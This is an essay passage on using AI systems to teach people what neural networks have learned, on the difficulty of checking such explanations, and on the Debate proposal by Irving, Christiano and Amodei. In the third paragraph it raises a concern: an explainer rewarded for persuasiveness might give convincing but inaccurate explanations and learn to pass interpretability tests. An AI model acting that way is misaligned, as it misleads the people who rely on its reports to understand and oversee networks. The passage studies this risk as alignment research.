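If a network's concepts are hard to learn, another AI system might teach them to people. Language models already describe individual neurons and weights, and Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to help write his account of the Riemann proof. A system could try many explanations of the same concept, find out which one a particular person follows, and supply any background they lack. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the alternative as people living in a world "built by knowledge that no human understands".

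The person then has to decide whether to believe the explanation. Someone who needed the teacher may be unable to check the explanation against the network, which would leave them in the position of the Martians listening to Simon. Lean can check the Riemann proof even if the English account of it is inaccurate, and a mathematician who finds that a step doesn't work in English can go back to the code. A world model has no such checker, because no formal statement specifies what a good explanation of the network would have to prove.

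An explanation can also be appealing but wrong without any intention to mislead. If people train an explainer by rewarding explanations they find convincing, its explanations may become simpler but less accurate. Researchers can test them by altering the network's activations, as they do with attribution graphs, but a capable explainer might learn to pass the usual tests with inaccurate explanations.

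Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggested in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) that two AI systems could argue opposite sides while a person judges. They hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than exposing one. If one system defended a 17-million-line proof and the other found a mistake, the second system could point to a single line, and the judge would have to check only that. Debate could catch many errors this way, but the judge might still not understand how the proof works. The method also requires evidence small enough to point to. If a Go move is bad because of a loose pattern across the whole board, the honest side may have no short argument that the judge can follow.

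Researchers can at least test whether an explanation has helped people understand a network. They can ask people to predict, without the explainer's help, what the network will do in new situations, including after changes the explanation didn't mention. People who predict well have learned something about the network, even if they can't verify everything the explainer told them. People who predict well only with the explainer's help have a useful aid, but they understand the network no better than before.
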